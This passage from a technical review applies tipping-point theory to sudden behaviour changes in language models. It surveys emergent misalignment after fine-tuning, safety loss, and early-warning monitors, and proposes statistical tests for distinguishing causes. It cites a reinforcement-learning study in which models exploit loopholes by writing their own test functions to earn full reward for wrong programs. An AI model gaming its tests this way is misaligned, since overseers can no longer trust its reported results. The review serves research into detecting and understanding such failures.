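They found something similar in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the right format. At 10% questions, one group of models stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20% questions, all 80 models scored about 25% or more.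 The models also split into two groups when measured by loss, which has no cut-off. Because the experiment continued the pretraining of a small, partly erased model, it differs from ordinary fine-tuning.

The random seed can affect when a model acquires an ability as much as it affects the final result. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the pretraining of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights, using ten seeds for each size. Models abruptly gained the ability to continue a repeated sequence, but at different steps, and some of the smaller ones never did. *PolyPythias* (2025), which introduced most of these repeated runs, found language modelling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. An average over many abilities can hide differences in when each one appears.

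Runs with different initial weights may start in different basins, so two groups of outcomes do not establish N-tipping. Isolating batch noise requires starting from the same weights and changing only the batches. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) did this with small transformers trained on artificial statements about 5,175 cities. The study pretrained 278 models with different seeds, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning on a new geometric task, accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50.

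They then fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 data orders each. Data order made a large difference only for models near the borderline between success and failure. For the others, the starting weights largely determined the outcome. Copying a successful model's internal representation into two poorly performing models raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27, but copying its output probabilities did not help.

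The starting point also matters in larger models. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo3-32B on arithmetic questions whose example answers ran 1, 2, 3. Accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, fell to 0% after 2.19 trillion, when the model followed the misleading pattern, and returned to 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. When they fine-tuned different checkpoints on the same insecure code, some became more misaligned and others slightly safer.

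Wen and colleagues rule out step-to-step oscillation at the edge of stability because one more training step hardly changed the answers, even at a high learning rate. This does not rule out N-tipping, which may take many small perturbations, because the checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart. Wen and colleagues suspect that the data in each interval determines which of two competing mechanisms prevails. That would be a form of batch noise, since the data was randomly shuffled. But the accuracy test compares the probabilities of fixed answers, so score gaps that drift back and forth across zero could produce the same swings without a second basin.

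### Harmful behaviour in repeated fine-tuning runs

Repeated fine-tuning runs have so far given more evidence of a spread in harmfulness than of two separate outcomes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five seeds for each setting, and harmfulness rose substantially in every case. In the most extreme example, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the seed.

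*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* includes much larger models, with up to 671 billion weights, but only two seeds for each. Emergent misalignment was significant for both seeds in two of the 12 open models and for just one seed in three others. Those three still showed some increase in misalignment with both seeds, so the split in significance doesn't by itself indicate a random switch. For Llama-3.1-70B, the increases were 0.99 and 2.06, and only the larger one was significant. DeepSeek-V3.1 had a wider gap between its seeds, with increases of 3.06 and 4.42, but both were significant. Two runs per model are also too few to show whether the outcomes fall into separate groups.

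The clearest evidence of random timing comes from reinforcement learning. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) collected 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights on programming tasks that contained loopholes. In one task, a model could write its own test function and earn full reward for a wrong program. Deng and colleagues defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts exploited the loophole.

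The onset varied between runs with the same settings. Across eight settings with ten runs each, the median onset of five runs predicted the median of the other five with an average error of 23.5%. A higher initial rate of cheating did not always mean an earlier onset. During training, a rare exploit can occur by chance, be rewarded and so become more common.

Larger batches should lengthen the wait for escape over a barrier, but they shorten the wait for a chance discovery. If a model finds the exploit once in 10,000 attempts, the first success takes about 40 training steps on average with 256 attempts per step, and about 10 with 1,024. Deng and colleagues did find that more attempts per task could make the onset earlier. The honest state in these runs may therefore have been unstable from the start, with chance determining only when the model found the first exploit for training to amplify.

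## Tests that tell a crossed threshold from a random switch

A single training run or conversation rarely shows why its behaviour changed. The possible causes lead to different results, however, when a tester repeats the run, changes the noise or undoes the drift. The definitions give these predictions:

| | B-tipping at a fold | N-tipping | Steep but smooth change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the change happens | Near one parameter value in every run | At a random time, with the parameter fixed | Around one parameter value in every run |
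| Waiting time at a fixed parameter | Short beyond the threshold, endless before it | Exponential, if the barrier is constant | None, because every reply has the current odds |
| Effect of more noise | Earlier and more scattered exits | Much shorter waits | Usually a flatter curve |
| Effect of reversing the drift | The new state lasts until a second threshold | There is no drift to reverse | The behaviour retraces the same curve |
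| Signs beforehand | Slower recovery, rising variance and autocorrelation | No trend | Sometimes the same signs as before a fold |

Mixed cases match more than one column, so one test is seldom enough. When the double well tilted slowly under noise, nearly all the balls left their valley within a narrow range of tilts, as in B-tipping, but the valley still existed when they left, as in N-tipping.

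### Resampling from the same context

The test that takes the least work starts from the exact text that preceded the first bad reply. The tester loads the checkpoints from before and after the suspected change and samples many replies from each, using new random seeds but the same temperature and system prompt. The same judge scores all the replies. The tester excludes the original bad reply because it was the reason for choosing this context.

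Suppose that the tester draws 1,000 replies per checkpoint, and 20 of the old checkpoint's replies are bad. A measured rate p from n independent replies has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and about twice that gives a 95% margin. Here are two possible results for the new checkpoint:

| Checkpoint | Bad replies | Rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 20 of 1,000 | 2.0% | ±0.9 points |
| New, case A | 23 of 1,000 | 2.3% | ±0.9 points |
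| New, case B | 310 of 1,000 | 31.0% | ±2.9 points |

In case A the rates differ by 0.3 ± 1.3 points, so the bad reply that started the investigation was probably a rare sample that the old checkpoint could also have produced. The rate may still have changed, since an increase of 1.6 points would also fit the data.

In case B the difference is 29 points, with a margin of ±3.0, so the change in weights clearly mattered. The old rate would have produced only about 20 of the 310 bad replies, so the drift accounts for about 94% of them. Chance still determined which of the 1,000 replies were bad.

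Case B does not establish B-tipping. If the choice between a good and a bad opening token decides the reply, a steady rise in the gap between their scores would explain the result without any attractor vanishing. The gap would rise by 3.1, from −3.9 at a rate of 2% to −0.8 at a rate of 31%.

Detecting a change in rare behaviour takes far more samples. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, the tester needs about 1,100 replies per checkpoint, compared with about 23,000 for a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%.

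A second context, cut just after the bad reply, shows whether that reply makes further bad replies more likely. If the old weights give 2% bad replies from the earlier context but 85% from the later one, the bad reply has moved the conversation into a state that persists even under the old weights, which would fit a lasting switch. If the old weights stay near 2% from both contexts and the new weights stay near 31%, the weights explain the difference and the bad reply had little lasting effect.

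### Timing the change in repeated runs

To estimate the rate of N-tipping in conversations, the tester keeps the weights fixed, runs many long conversations and notes when each one switches. Conversations that end without a switch also count, because their turns add to the total time spent in the good state. For example, if 10 of 200 conversations switch within 50 turns, at turn 25 on average, the good state has lasted for 190 × 50 + 10 × 25 = 9,750 turns. The estimated rate is 10/9,750, or about one switch per thousand turns.

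If noise causes the switches and the barrier stays constant, conversations still in the good state at turn 40 should switch as often per turn as those at turn 10. A changing rate does not rule out noise, because the barrier can change. In Farid's repetition loops, the barrier grew as the loop continued, so the chance of escape fell. If every conversation switches at the same turn, even with different seeds, the growing context is a more likely cause than a random draw.

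To test the training loop, the tester restarts it ten times from the last good checkpoint, including Adam's running averages, and feeds in the remaining examples in a new random order each time. If the behaviour changes again in all ten restarts, the true share of runs that change is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. If it changes in only one, the share is at most 39%, with the same confidence, and the order of the examples played a large part in the original change. Even ten similar changes could come from either a fold or a steep smooth curve.

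### Changing the noise

If a fixed barrier Δ separates two kinds of text, the rate of switching between them at temperature T is proportional to exp(−Δ/T). A plot of the logarithm of the rate against 1/T is then a straight line with slope −Δ. A bend in the line suggests that the barrier also changes with temperature.

A straight line alone does not establish noise-induced tipping, because a rare sample follows the same softmax law. The tester also has to check whether the bad behaviour persists after the sample that started it.

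Greedy decoding can also mislead in the opposite direction, by hiding a change. In case B above, the score gap is negative at both checkpoints, so greedy decoding would choose the good opening every time and show no change. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 doubles the effective gaps, and the rates of the bad opening become 0.04% and 17%. To find out what users will see, a tester should sample at the temperature users will get and treat greedy decoding as an additional test.

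Doubling the batch size at a fixed learning rate halves the noise strength D in training. In the double well at a tilt of 0.3, halving D lengthened the average wait for an escape from 1,300 to about 200,000 time units. A change that happens at nearly the same training step with batch sizes of 32, 64 and 128 is therefore unlikely to be an escape over a barrier.

### Stepping through interpolated weights

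To look between two checkpoints, the tester can build intermediate models with the weights

θ(s) = θ_old + s(θ_new − θ_old),

where s runs from 0 to 1. For a LoRA adapter and the model it started from, this is the same as raising γ from zero. The straight line may differ from the path that training took, so neighbouring checkpoints are better endpoints than the first and the last.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) moved a model's weights along straight lines. They took a "danger" direction from the weight change caused by fine-tuning on harmful examples, and a "safety" direction from training on preferences for safe answers. Steps in the danger direction consistently made the model less safe, and steps in the safety direction made it safer.

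They then tracked Qwen3-8B while it trained on 5,000 ordinary instructions. At first its weights moved quickly in the danger direction, reaching a distance of 6.0, but its safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. Later the weights moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1.0. They relate this to a "safety basin", a region where the weights can change without much loss of safety. This is not a basin in the dynamical sense, because the experiment doesn't show that displaced weights return by themselves. A score gap that approaches zero could also produce a slow decline followed by a fast one.

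With fresh prompts, the shape of such a curve can't reveal a fold. Under plain sampling, the probability of a reply is a product of softmax probabilities, and each of them changes continuously with the weights. Any apparent jump therefore becomes a slope if the steps in s are small enough. Two further measurements are more informative:

- **Longer conversations.** If only a score gap has moved and earlier replies don't affect later ones, the rate of bad replies is the same at turn 50 as at turn 1. If the good state is metastable, more conversations have left it by turn 50, so the curve rises at a smaller s.
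- **One continuing conversation.** The tester raises s in small steps while the same conversation goes on, then lowers it again. If the tone turns hostile at s = 0.7 and polite again only at s = 0.4, both tones were possible in between.

The second measurement needs to be repeated at a slower pace, because even a system with one stable state lags behind a changing parameter. Doubling the number of turns at each step shrinks a gap caused by lag by about half, but changes a gap caused by two coexisting states much less. Noise can also narrow a gap caused by coexisting states. In the double well with slow tilting, the folds are 0.77 apart, but with D = 0.005 the typical exits are about 0.60 apart.

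### Reversing the drift

Loading the old weights and starting a fresh conversation restores the old behaviour by definition, so a successful rollback can't show whether the change had hysteresis. When OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025, the flattery would have decreased in new chats whether it came from a fold, a smooth drift or an unlucky training run.

Hysteresis can appear only where something carries history past the change:

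| What carries the history | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Context | Load the old weights in the middle of a conversation that has turned bad, and continue it |
| Stored memory | Load the old weights and compare users' existing memories with empty ones |
| Training process | Keep the current weights, reverse the data mix gradually and continue training |

The training test takes the most work. A developer could raise the share of harmful examples from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, training at each share until the behaviour settles, and then lower it the same way. If the model turns harmful at 60% on the way up and recovers at 30% on the way down, two kinds of behaviour are stable between those shares. *An Emergent Mirage* came closest to this test, but it switched the data all at once. Its apparent effect of training history came largely from reply length. A new attempt should match the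 lengths of the harmful and harmless answers and again compare two speeds of changing the share.

After a random switch in a conversation, the tester has no drift to reverse and can only wait for the model to switch back, remove the bad text or start a new conversation.

### Critical slowing down

All the tests so far take place after the change. Critical slowing down is a possible sign beforehand, and it follows from the shape of the valley. Close to a valley floor the downhill pull is proportional to the distance y from it:

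dy = −ky dt + √(2D) dW.

The recovery rate k is the curvature of the valley. Many papers call it λ, but Ashwin and colleagues use λ for the parameter in their definitions.

In a short time dt, the pull multiplies y by 1 − k dt, which lowers its variance S by about 2kS dt. The kicks add 2D dt. The variance stops changing when the two are equal, so

S = D/k.

The same equation gives the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, the correlation between one measurement and the next. Without kicks, y is multiplied by exp(−kΔt) in the time Δt between measurements. The new kicks are independent of the old position, so the correlation is also exp(−kΔt). As the system approaches a fold, the curvature k falls to zero, so in this approximation the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1.

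For the left valley of the double well, with D = 0.005 and one unit of time between measurements, the values are:

| Tilt h | Recovery rate k | Variance D/k | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.0025 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1.68 | 0.0030 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 1.32 | 0.0038 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.0058 | 0.42 |

These changes are modest, although half the balls in the slow ramp had left by a tilt of 0.3. They are also hard to measure. An autocorrelation estimated from 100 measurements has a standard error of nearly 0.1, so a tester could easily miss the rise from 0.27 to 0.42. A fine-tuning run of 400 steps with a checkpoint every ten steps gives only 40 measurements.

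The signal comes late because, near a fold, the recovery rate k is proportional to the square root of the distance to it, so the system has to cover three-quarters of the remaining distance before k halves. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in higher-dimensional systems the usual indicators may appear only very close to the bifurcation, later than a one-dimensional model would suggest.

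In pure N-tipping the parameter is constant, so k, the variance and the autocorrelation show no trend before the escape. A trend can appear in the mixed case, where the parameter drifts and makes the valley shallower before noise pushes the system out.

### Misses and false alarms

Experiments have confirmed the theory in systems that researchers understood well. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews a study in which yeast populations recovered more slowly as they neared a fold bifurcation, and another in which a whole lake showed warning signs before a change that researchers had induced. It also lists many systems that do not fit the pattern.

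Some systems collapse without the usual rise in variance, and in some the variance falls. In a model of three species living in six connected patches, a small increase in environmental randomness wiped out the top predator, but the variance and skew of the populations didn't change beforehand. In another model, the variance of a prey population fell as predation approached the level at which the prey died out. Both models were chaotic, so neither had a stable equilibrium that gradually weakened before the collapse.

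The choice of measurement can also hide a real signal. In a population model of juveniles, adults and predators approaching a fold bifurcation, the warning signs appeared only when the noise acted on the juveniles alone, and then only in the number of juveniles. Testers of language models face this problem on a larger scale, since a single alignment score may not reflect the direction in which recovery slows.

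False alarms occur because a valley can flatten and steepen again without vanishing. Boettiger and colleagues describe a grazed population that declined smoothly, with no bifurcation, while its variance and autocorrelation rose. A steep but smooth change in a language model could produce the same signs.

Variance can fall as escape becomes more likely. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, considered a valley that narrows while its barrier keeps its height. Halving the valley's width makes its curvature four times as large. The variance then drops to a quarter and the autocorrelation also falls, which looks like growing stability. But the average wait before escape also drops to a quarter, because the larger curvatures make the factor in front of the exponential in Kramers' formula four times smaller, while the exponential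 is unchanged.

In a simulation of 5,000 populations of an animal that was losing its territory, variance and autocorrelation both fell by more than half, and no population lasted beyond 871 units of time. If the valley around a stable state becomes narrower and shallower at once, the two effects can cancel and leave no trend.

*Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026) treats recovery and escape as separate questions. Between two settings of its experiment, a warm state's recovery time roughly doubled, while its distance to the edge of its basin halved. Larger or more frequent excursions are evidence about escape, but they do not prove that recovery has slowed.

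Even a genuine signal may have little practical use, as *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports for the collapse of honey bee colonies.

### Warnings tried on language models

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of advance warning in generated text in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, which studies repetition loops. They sampled ten replies to each of 3,630 prompts from three models at temperature 0.7. They counted a reply as a failure if it entered a loop that lasted until the 4,096-token limit. They defined the onset as the first token of the first loop, before any repetition was visible.

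They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal state at every token, to raise an alarm before the onset. They set each alarm's threshold so that it would go off in about 5% of healthy replies. For comparison, they also tested random alarms and simple rules, one of which used *entropy*, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token. The table gives the share of first alarms that came before the loop:

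| Model | Probe | Random alarms | Entropy rule | Probe's median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 66% | 25% | 11% | 172 tokens before onset |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 34% | 12% | 137 tokens before onset |
| Mistral-7B | 26% | 17% | 8% | 108 tokens after onset |

The entropy rule did worse than random alarms because a model becomes confident only once the text has started to repeat. Standard scores did not show these differences. A rule that flagged a reply only once it reached the length limit separated loops from healthy replies almost perfectly, although by then the loop had used up all the remaining tokens.

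The weights and temperature were constant, so drift in them did not cause the loops. If each loop had begun with one unpredictable draw, a probe should have done no better than random alarms. The results for Apertus and Llama suggest that the text was often heading for a loop well before the first repeated phrase. The probes may partly have been detecting length, since loops in these two models usually began after a healthy reply would have ended. On prompts from sources that the probes had not trained on, the share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

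These probes learned from labelled examples and did not measure variance or recovery. One small exploratory experiment looked for a rise in variance in 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model broke its instructions in 21 of them, usually abruptly and most often around turn 10, with no rise in variance beforehand. However, the experimenter read the model's internal state only every five turns, starting at turn 5, so a break at turn 10 had only one earlier reading, which is too few to show a trend.

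In 14 dialogues, the model had to avoid contractions. Its internal state at turn 5 correctly predicted whether the dialogue would fail in 10 of them (71.4%). Nine of the dialogues failed, so always predicting failure would have been correct in nine.

Nghiem and colleagues measured how far a model's internal state had moved during fine-tuning, not how quickly it recovered. Their monitor gave an average lead of only 0.4 training steps. Its five false alarms all came in runs that later became dangerous, so it sometimes detected a change before the misalignment rate crossed the 6% cutoff.

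*What do Uncertainty Lens tell about Emergent Misalignment?* reports a raised lag-1 autocorrelation in models that are already misaligned, but it correlates the entropy at one token with the entropy at the next within a reply. Critical slowing down would require a trend across checkpoints before the change. High values in the paper's measure mean that uncertain tokens tend to follow one another, which the paper interprets as uncertainty about whether to behave well or badly, rather than about wording. Overall uncertainty did not indicate misalignment, because it rose just as much in a model fine-tuned on harmless data.

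A direct test would disturb the model and time its recovery. At each checkpoint, the tester could insert the same hostile sentence into many polite conversations and count the turns until the extra hostility has halved. If this takes 2 turns at step 10, 2.4 at step 20 and 3.5 at step 30, the recovery rates (ln 2 divided by the halving time) are 0.35, 0.29 and 0.20 per turn. Near a fold under steady drift, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly to zero. The squares here are 0.120, 0.083 and 0.039, which would put the fold at about step 40. Jones measured this kind of slowing in the loop that feeds back averages, but none of these studies of ordinary text timed recovery across fine-tuning checkpoints.

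## Where the distinction breaks down in large learned systems

Distinguishing clearly between B-tipping and N-tipping requires slow drift, weak noise and a parameter separate from the state. Language models fit none of these conditions well. Random sampling can remove exact bifurcations, and weights and text have far too many dimensions to be modelled as a ball in a valley. A single change in the weights can also alter both the barrier between states and the noise.

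### Sampling removes exact bifurcations

Suppose a model sees only the last K tokens and samples from the full softmax distribution at a temperature above zero. Its long-run behaviour then has no exact bifurcation, however the weights change. The proof starts from the Markov chain that Zekri and colleagues describe:

1. The state is the window of K tokens, and the next window depends only on the present one and a random draw.
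2. Every token has a nonzero probability, so any window can follow any other after exactly K tokens. Let ε be the smallest probability of such a change.
3. For any target window, some starting window makes it most likely and another makes it least likely. Over a further K tokens, every start has at least a chance ε of landing on each of these two. The gap between the highest and lowest probability therefore shrinks by a factor of at least 1 − 2ε.
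4. Repeating this closes the gap, so the model eventually forgets its prompt and approaches a single long-run distribution π.
5. This π is the only solution of the linear equations πQ = π whose entries add up to 1, where Q is the table of transition probabilities. The entries of Q vary smoothly with the weights, so π does too.

The last step requires a smooth network, and Jones notes that a mixture-of-experts model can jump where its router switches experts. If the network is smooth, there is always exactly one long-run distribution. The double well behaves the same way under noise, since its long-run distribution changes smoothly even as the tilt passes the fold at 0.385.

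However, the proof gives no useful limit on how long convergence takes. Zekri and colleagues count about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions for GPT-3, so ε is below 10⁻⁹⁶⁰⁰, and their bound guarantees convergence only after a text far too long to generate.

A toy model with two tokens, A and B, and a context window of one token shows what happens before then. After A, A scores 8 − g higher than B. After B, B scores 8 + g higher than A. Fine-tuning slowly raises g, which favours B. At temperature 1, the probability of switching from A to B is a = 1/(1 + e^(8−g)), and the probability of switching back is b = 1/(1 + e^(8+g)).

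| g | Long-run share of B | Chance of B after 100 tokens, starting from A | Greedy text, starting from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% | A forever |
| 2 | 98% | 22% | A forever |
| 4 | 99.97% | 84% | A forever |
| 6 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | A forever |
| 9 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | B forever |

The value of g at which the same model tips depends on what is measured. The long-run share of B passes one half at g = 0, the chance of B after 100 tokens passes one half at about g = 3, and greedily decoded text changes abruptly at exactly g = 8.

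Greedy decoding breaks the second step of the proof because it gives every token but one a probability of zero. With a fixed window, the text must eventually enter a repeating cycle, and several cycles can coexist. In the example, greedy text that starts with B stays with B until g falls below −8, so there is hysteresis between −8 and 8.

Samplers that discard unlikely tokens can also restore exact thresholds. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* states the usual conditions for a single long-run distribution: every context must be reachable from every other, and the chain must not cycle with a fixed period. Suppose the sampler keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of 90%. When g is below 5.80, the sampler discards B after A, so the text never leaves A. Just above 5.80, the text leaves A after about ten tokens on average.

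In a real conversation, the context grows until the window is full. If it could grow without limit, a regime could become permanent under full sampling. For example, if a repetition loop has a 10% chance of ending in its first cycle and that chance halves with each later cycle, the chances add up to 20%, so at least 80% of such loops never end. In Farid's measurements the barrier levelled off, which rules out permanence for those loops. Most conversations end long before the window is full, so their users never see the long-run distribution.

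### Relaxation time as a substitute criterion

A regime can therefore matter without being permanent, if it lasts long enough relative to the conversation. The *relaxation time* of a chain is how long the slowest-fading trace of its starting point takes to shrink by a factor of e, or about 2.7. In a two-state chain it is close to 1/(a + b), which gives 1,491 tokens at g = 0 and 56 at g = 4. The two-state conversation with switching probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 has a relaxation time of about 900 turns.

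With more states, the relaxation time is usually defined as 1/γ, where the *spectral gap* γ is 1 minus the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of Q. *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* (2023) quotes a standard result for reversible chains, which look the same run forwards or backwards once they have settled. From the worst starting point, such a chain needs at least (1/γ − 1) ln(1/(2d)) steps to come within a distance d of its long-run distribution. At g = 0 and d = 0.05, this is at least 3,400 tokens, so a 100-token reply provides little information about the long-run distribution.

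This suggests defining the two labels relative to the length of a test. A regime counts as stable if text settles into it in much less time than the test lasts and usually stays for much longer. If the weights change until the average time before leaving is shorter than the test, drift has in practice removed the regime. If text leaves while that average is still much longer than the test, the exit is N-tipping. In the example, the average time before leaving A falls below 1,000 tokens at g = 1.1 and below 100 tokens at g = 3.4, so the threshold depends on the length of the test.

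*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar separation of timescales for models that reason step by step. In a metastable system, a chain is far more likely to return to one of a few representative states than to move between them. The paper replaces the full chain with a "meta-chain" whose states are clusters of text.

In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) repeatedly picked a random position in a text, hid its token and used a masked language model to draw a replacement based on the text on both sides. This process provably has a single long-run distribution, but with the model BERT, the text stayed in some regimes for hundreds to thousands of steps before it escaped.

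Their theorem covers basins that the text can leave only by replacing a token whose score leads by at least Δ. The chance of leaving in one step is at most V exp(−Δ/T), where V is the vocabulary size and T is the temperature. With 30,000 tokens and a lead of 15, this bound is about 0.9% at temperature 1 and three in a billion at temperature 0.5. They also examined 200 sample texts, each with 90 exclamation marks among its 100 tokens. In every sample, the expected next change was towards more exclamation marks.

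A chatbot never revises its earlier tokens, so these lifetimes don't apply to it. But they do show that a system with a single long-run distribution can still have separate regimes.

Relaxation time also depends on what the tester counts as a state. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) had models rewrite sentences repeatedly and estimated spectral gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, which correspond to relaxation times of 2.4 to 3.3 rewrites. Yet in a test of 500 rewrites with GPT-4o-mini, more than two-thirds of the chains were still producing new sentences at the end. The estimate combined all rarely visited sentences into one state, so it describes movement among the frequently visited ones. A tester studying a change of tone should estimate the relaxation time for tones, not for exact wordings.

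Noise also blurs where a regime ends. In *Noise-induced transitions between coexisting limit cycles beyond saddle-node bifurcations*, Ortega-Piwonka, Used and colleagues (2026) simulated a system with two stable cycles that coexist only between folds at parameter values of −1.168 and 1.238. With noise, the system kept returning to where a cycle had been, even past the fold that removed it, because movement there is slow. They therefore counted both states as present wherever each occurred at least 2% of the time. At low noise, even very long simulations may not settle, and if they don't, the measured share of time in each state still depends on the starting point.

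### Too many directions, and perhaps no landscape

In the double well, a single parameter determines the distance to the fold. Even a small adapter has millions of trainable parameters, so the weights at which a kind of text loses stability form a surface instead of a point. Two training runs of equal length can cross this surface in different places, or one can cross it while the other does not.

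A large learned system may not have a landscape either. Feudel points out that a height function, or *potential*, always exists in one dimension. In higher dimensions it exists only if the force is everywhere the downhill slope of a single function, which is not true of most nonlinear systems. Without a potential, there is no barrier height to use in Kramers' formula. A quasi-potential can replace the potential, but calculating one requires knowing both the rule of motion and the noise along the possible escape routes.

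A walker who completes a loop on real hills returns to the same height. The equivalent for a random process is *detailed balance*, which means that a trip around any closed loop is equally likely in either direction. Sana and colleagues in effect tested this by changing two tokens of a text in either order and adding up the log-probability ratios along each route. In five masked models, the two totals differed by an average of 0.64 to 0.80. A difference of 0.7 means that one direction around the loop is about twice as likely as the other, so no height function can reproduce these probabilities.

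Ordinary generation fails the condition even more clearly, because a three-word window can move from "the cat sat" to "cat sat on" in one step but cannot return in one step.

In the loop that feeds back averages, the network's layers eliminate the energy landscape. Jones shows that if the layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B passed their input through unchanged, an energy would fall at every step until the loop came to rest. With the real layers, the loop can alternate between "is" and "it" forever. Because this cycle returns to its starting point, no quantity can fall at every step.

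The threshold for chaos differs between prompts. Jones mapped the combinations of temperature and steering strength at which the loop is chaotic for 19 prompts. The chaotic region of the original prompt overlapped with those of the others by only 1 to 37%. Of all the settings, 48.3% were chaotic for at least one prompt, but only 3.0% were chaotic for at least half of the prompts.

Fine-tuned models also respond unevenly across questions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 out of 100, and the model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning explained 20 to 50% of the variation. If prompts tip at different steps, their average score can rise smoothly even though the score on each prompt jumps, just as an average over seeds can.

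High dimension doesn't rule out a simple threshold, however, because all but one direction may recover quickly. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, derived such a reduction for recurrent networks. Just past a fold, if every other direction is stable, the position κ along the slow direction follows

dκ/dt = r + κ²,

however many dimensions the network has. Here r measures the distance past the fold. Starting from κ = 0, the state needs about π/(2√r) units of time to get away, which is 16 units for r = 0.01 and 157 for r = 0.0001. They found the predicted slow points in small recurrent networks trained on memory tasks.

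Jones's loop also seems to use few of its 896 dimensions. The *Kaplan–Yorke dimension* estimates how many dimensions a chaotic attractor fills. If small differences grow at a rate λ₁ in one direction and shrink faster than that in all others, it is

1 + λ₁/|λ₂|,

where λ₂ is the next-largest rate. At one chaotic setting, λ₁ was 0.274 and λ₂ was −1.052, which gives 1.26. At three other settings, the estimates lay between 1.13 and 1.43.

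These numbers come from only four settings of one small model, with one prompt and one steering direction, in a loop unlike ordinary generation. They describe the state at fixed weights, so they don't show how many directions matter when fine-tuning changes the weights. Jones also has not shown that the whole loop reduces to one dimension. At one stable "is it" cycle, each repetition shrank a disturbance to 27% of its size in the slowest direction and to 6% in the next, so neither direction was negligible.

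*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that safety depends on a limited set of directions in weight space. It cites a finding that removing 3% of particular weights destroys a model's safety, while removing a similar share elsewhere leaves its abilities intact. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task starts almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the loss then bends the path towards them. If the acceleration towards them is constant, the displacement grows with the square of time, so a tenth of the way through a run it has reached only 1% of its final size. There may therefore be little early warning even when safety depends on only a few directions.

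A potential may also exist at a coarser level. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) treated each complete output as one state. In one task, models had to turn a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) into another such word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only five valid words in 20,000 attempts and got stuck at "ATTITUDE". GPT-5 Nano produced 645, and for 140 triples of these words, the probability of cycling through the three words was the same in both directions, within measurement error.

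A second task was to improve mathematical formulas, with 50,228 recorded steps. Differences in a fitted potential correlated at 0.92 with the measured log-ratios of forward and backward probabilities. This is good evidence for an approximate landscape in narrow tasks at fixed weights. Whether conversations have such a landscape, and how fine-tuning would reshape it, are open questions.

### One change moves both the barrier and the noise

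An experimenter can change the tilt of the double well without changing the noise, but in a language model a change in the weights can affect both, as can a change in temperature.

A change in the weights that multiplies every score by 0.8 has the same effect as raising the temperature from 1 to 1.25. In the two-state conversation, it would raise the probability of switching to the bad state from exp(−6.9), or 0.001 per turn, to exp(−5.5), or 0.004. A tester could describe this as a fall in the barrier from 6.9 to 5.5 or as a 25% rise in the noise. Both descriptions give every text the same probability, so a tester cannot tell which is correct from any number of samples.

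In a model of brain cells, such coupling can strongly affect a threshold. Ah-Weng and Rajpal (2026), in *Collective Dynamics in Spiking Neural Networks Beyond Dale's Principle*, simulated 1,000 connected neurons that exchange brief pulses, varying a constant input current and the spread σ of the connection strengths. Without connections, a neuron's resting state loses stability in a bifurcation at a current of about 3.80.

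With weak connections, the network jumped from silence to activity at this current. With strong ones, the two plotted measures of activity hardly changed there, because the network was already active below it. The equations still contained the single neuron's bifurcation, but raising the current would have produced no visible jump. At a fixed current below 3.80, however, raising σ, the same setting that removed this jump, caused a sharp increase in activity.

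Ah-Weng and Rajpal call the activity noise-driven, but the network receives no random input once the simulation starts. The irregular pulses come from connection strengths that the program draws once and keeps fixed. Below the critical current the activity eventually dies out, and it lasts longer as σ rises. They waited 5,000 milliseconds and recorded the next 10,000, so activity that would have ended later looked permanent. The case supports the idea that one setting can control both coupling and fluctuations, but it doesn't measure how strongly fine-tuning links the two in a language model.

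The coupling affects only mixed cases. If the weights are fixed, the barrier and the noise are both constant, and a lasting random switch is still N-tipping. Greedy decoding keeps the sampling noise at zero however the weights change. Even in a mixed case, the increase from 0.001 to 0.004 per turn is clear, although it is arbitrary how much of it we attribute to a lower barrier and how much to stronger noise.

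### When training moves too fast

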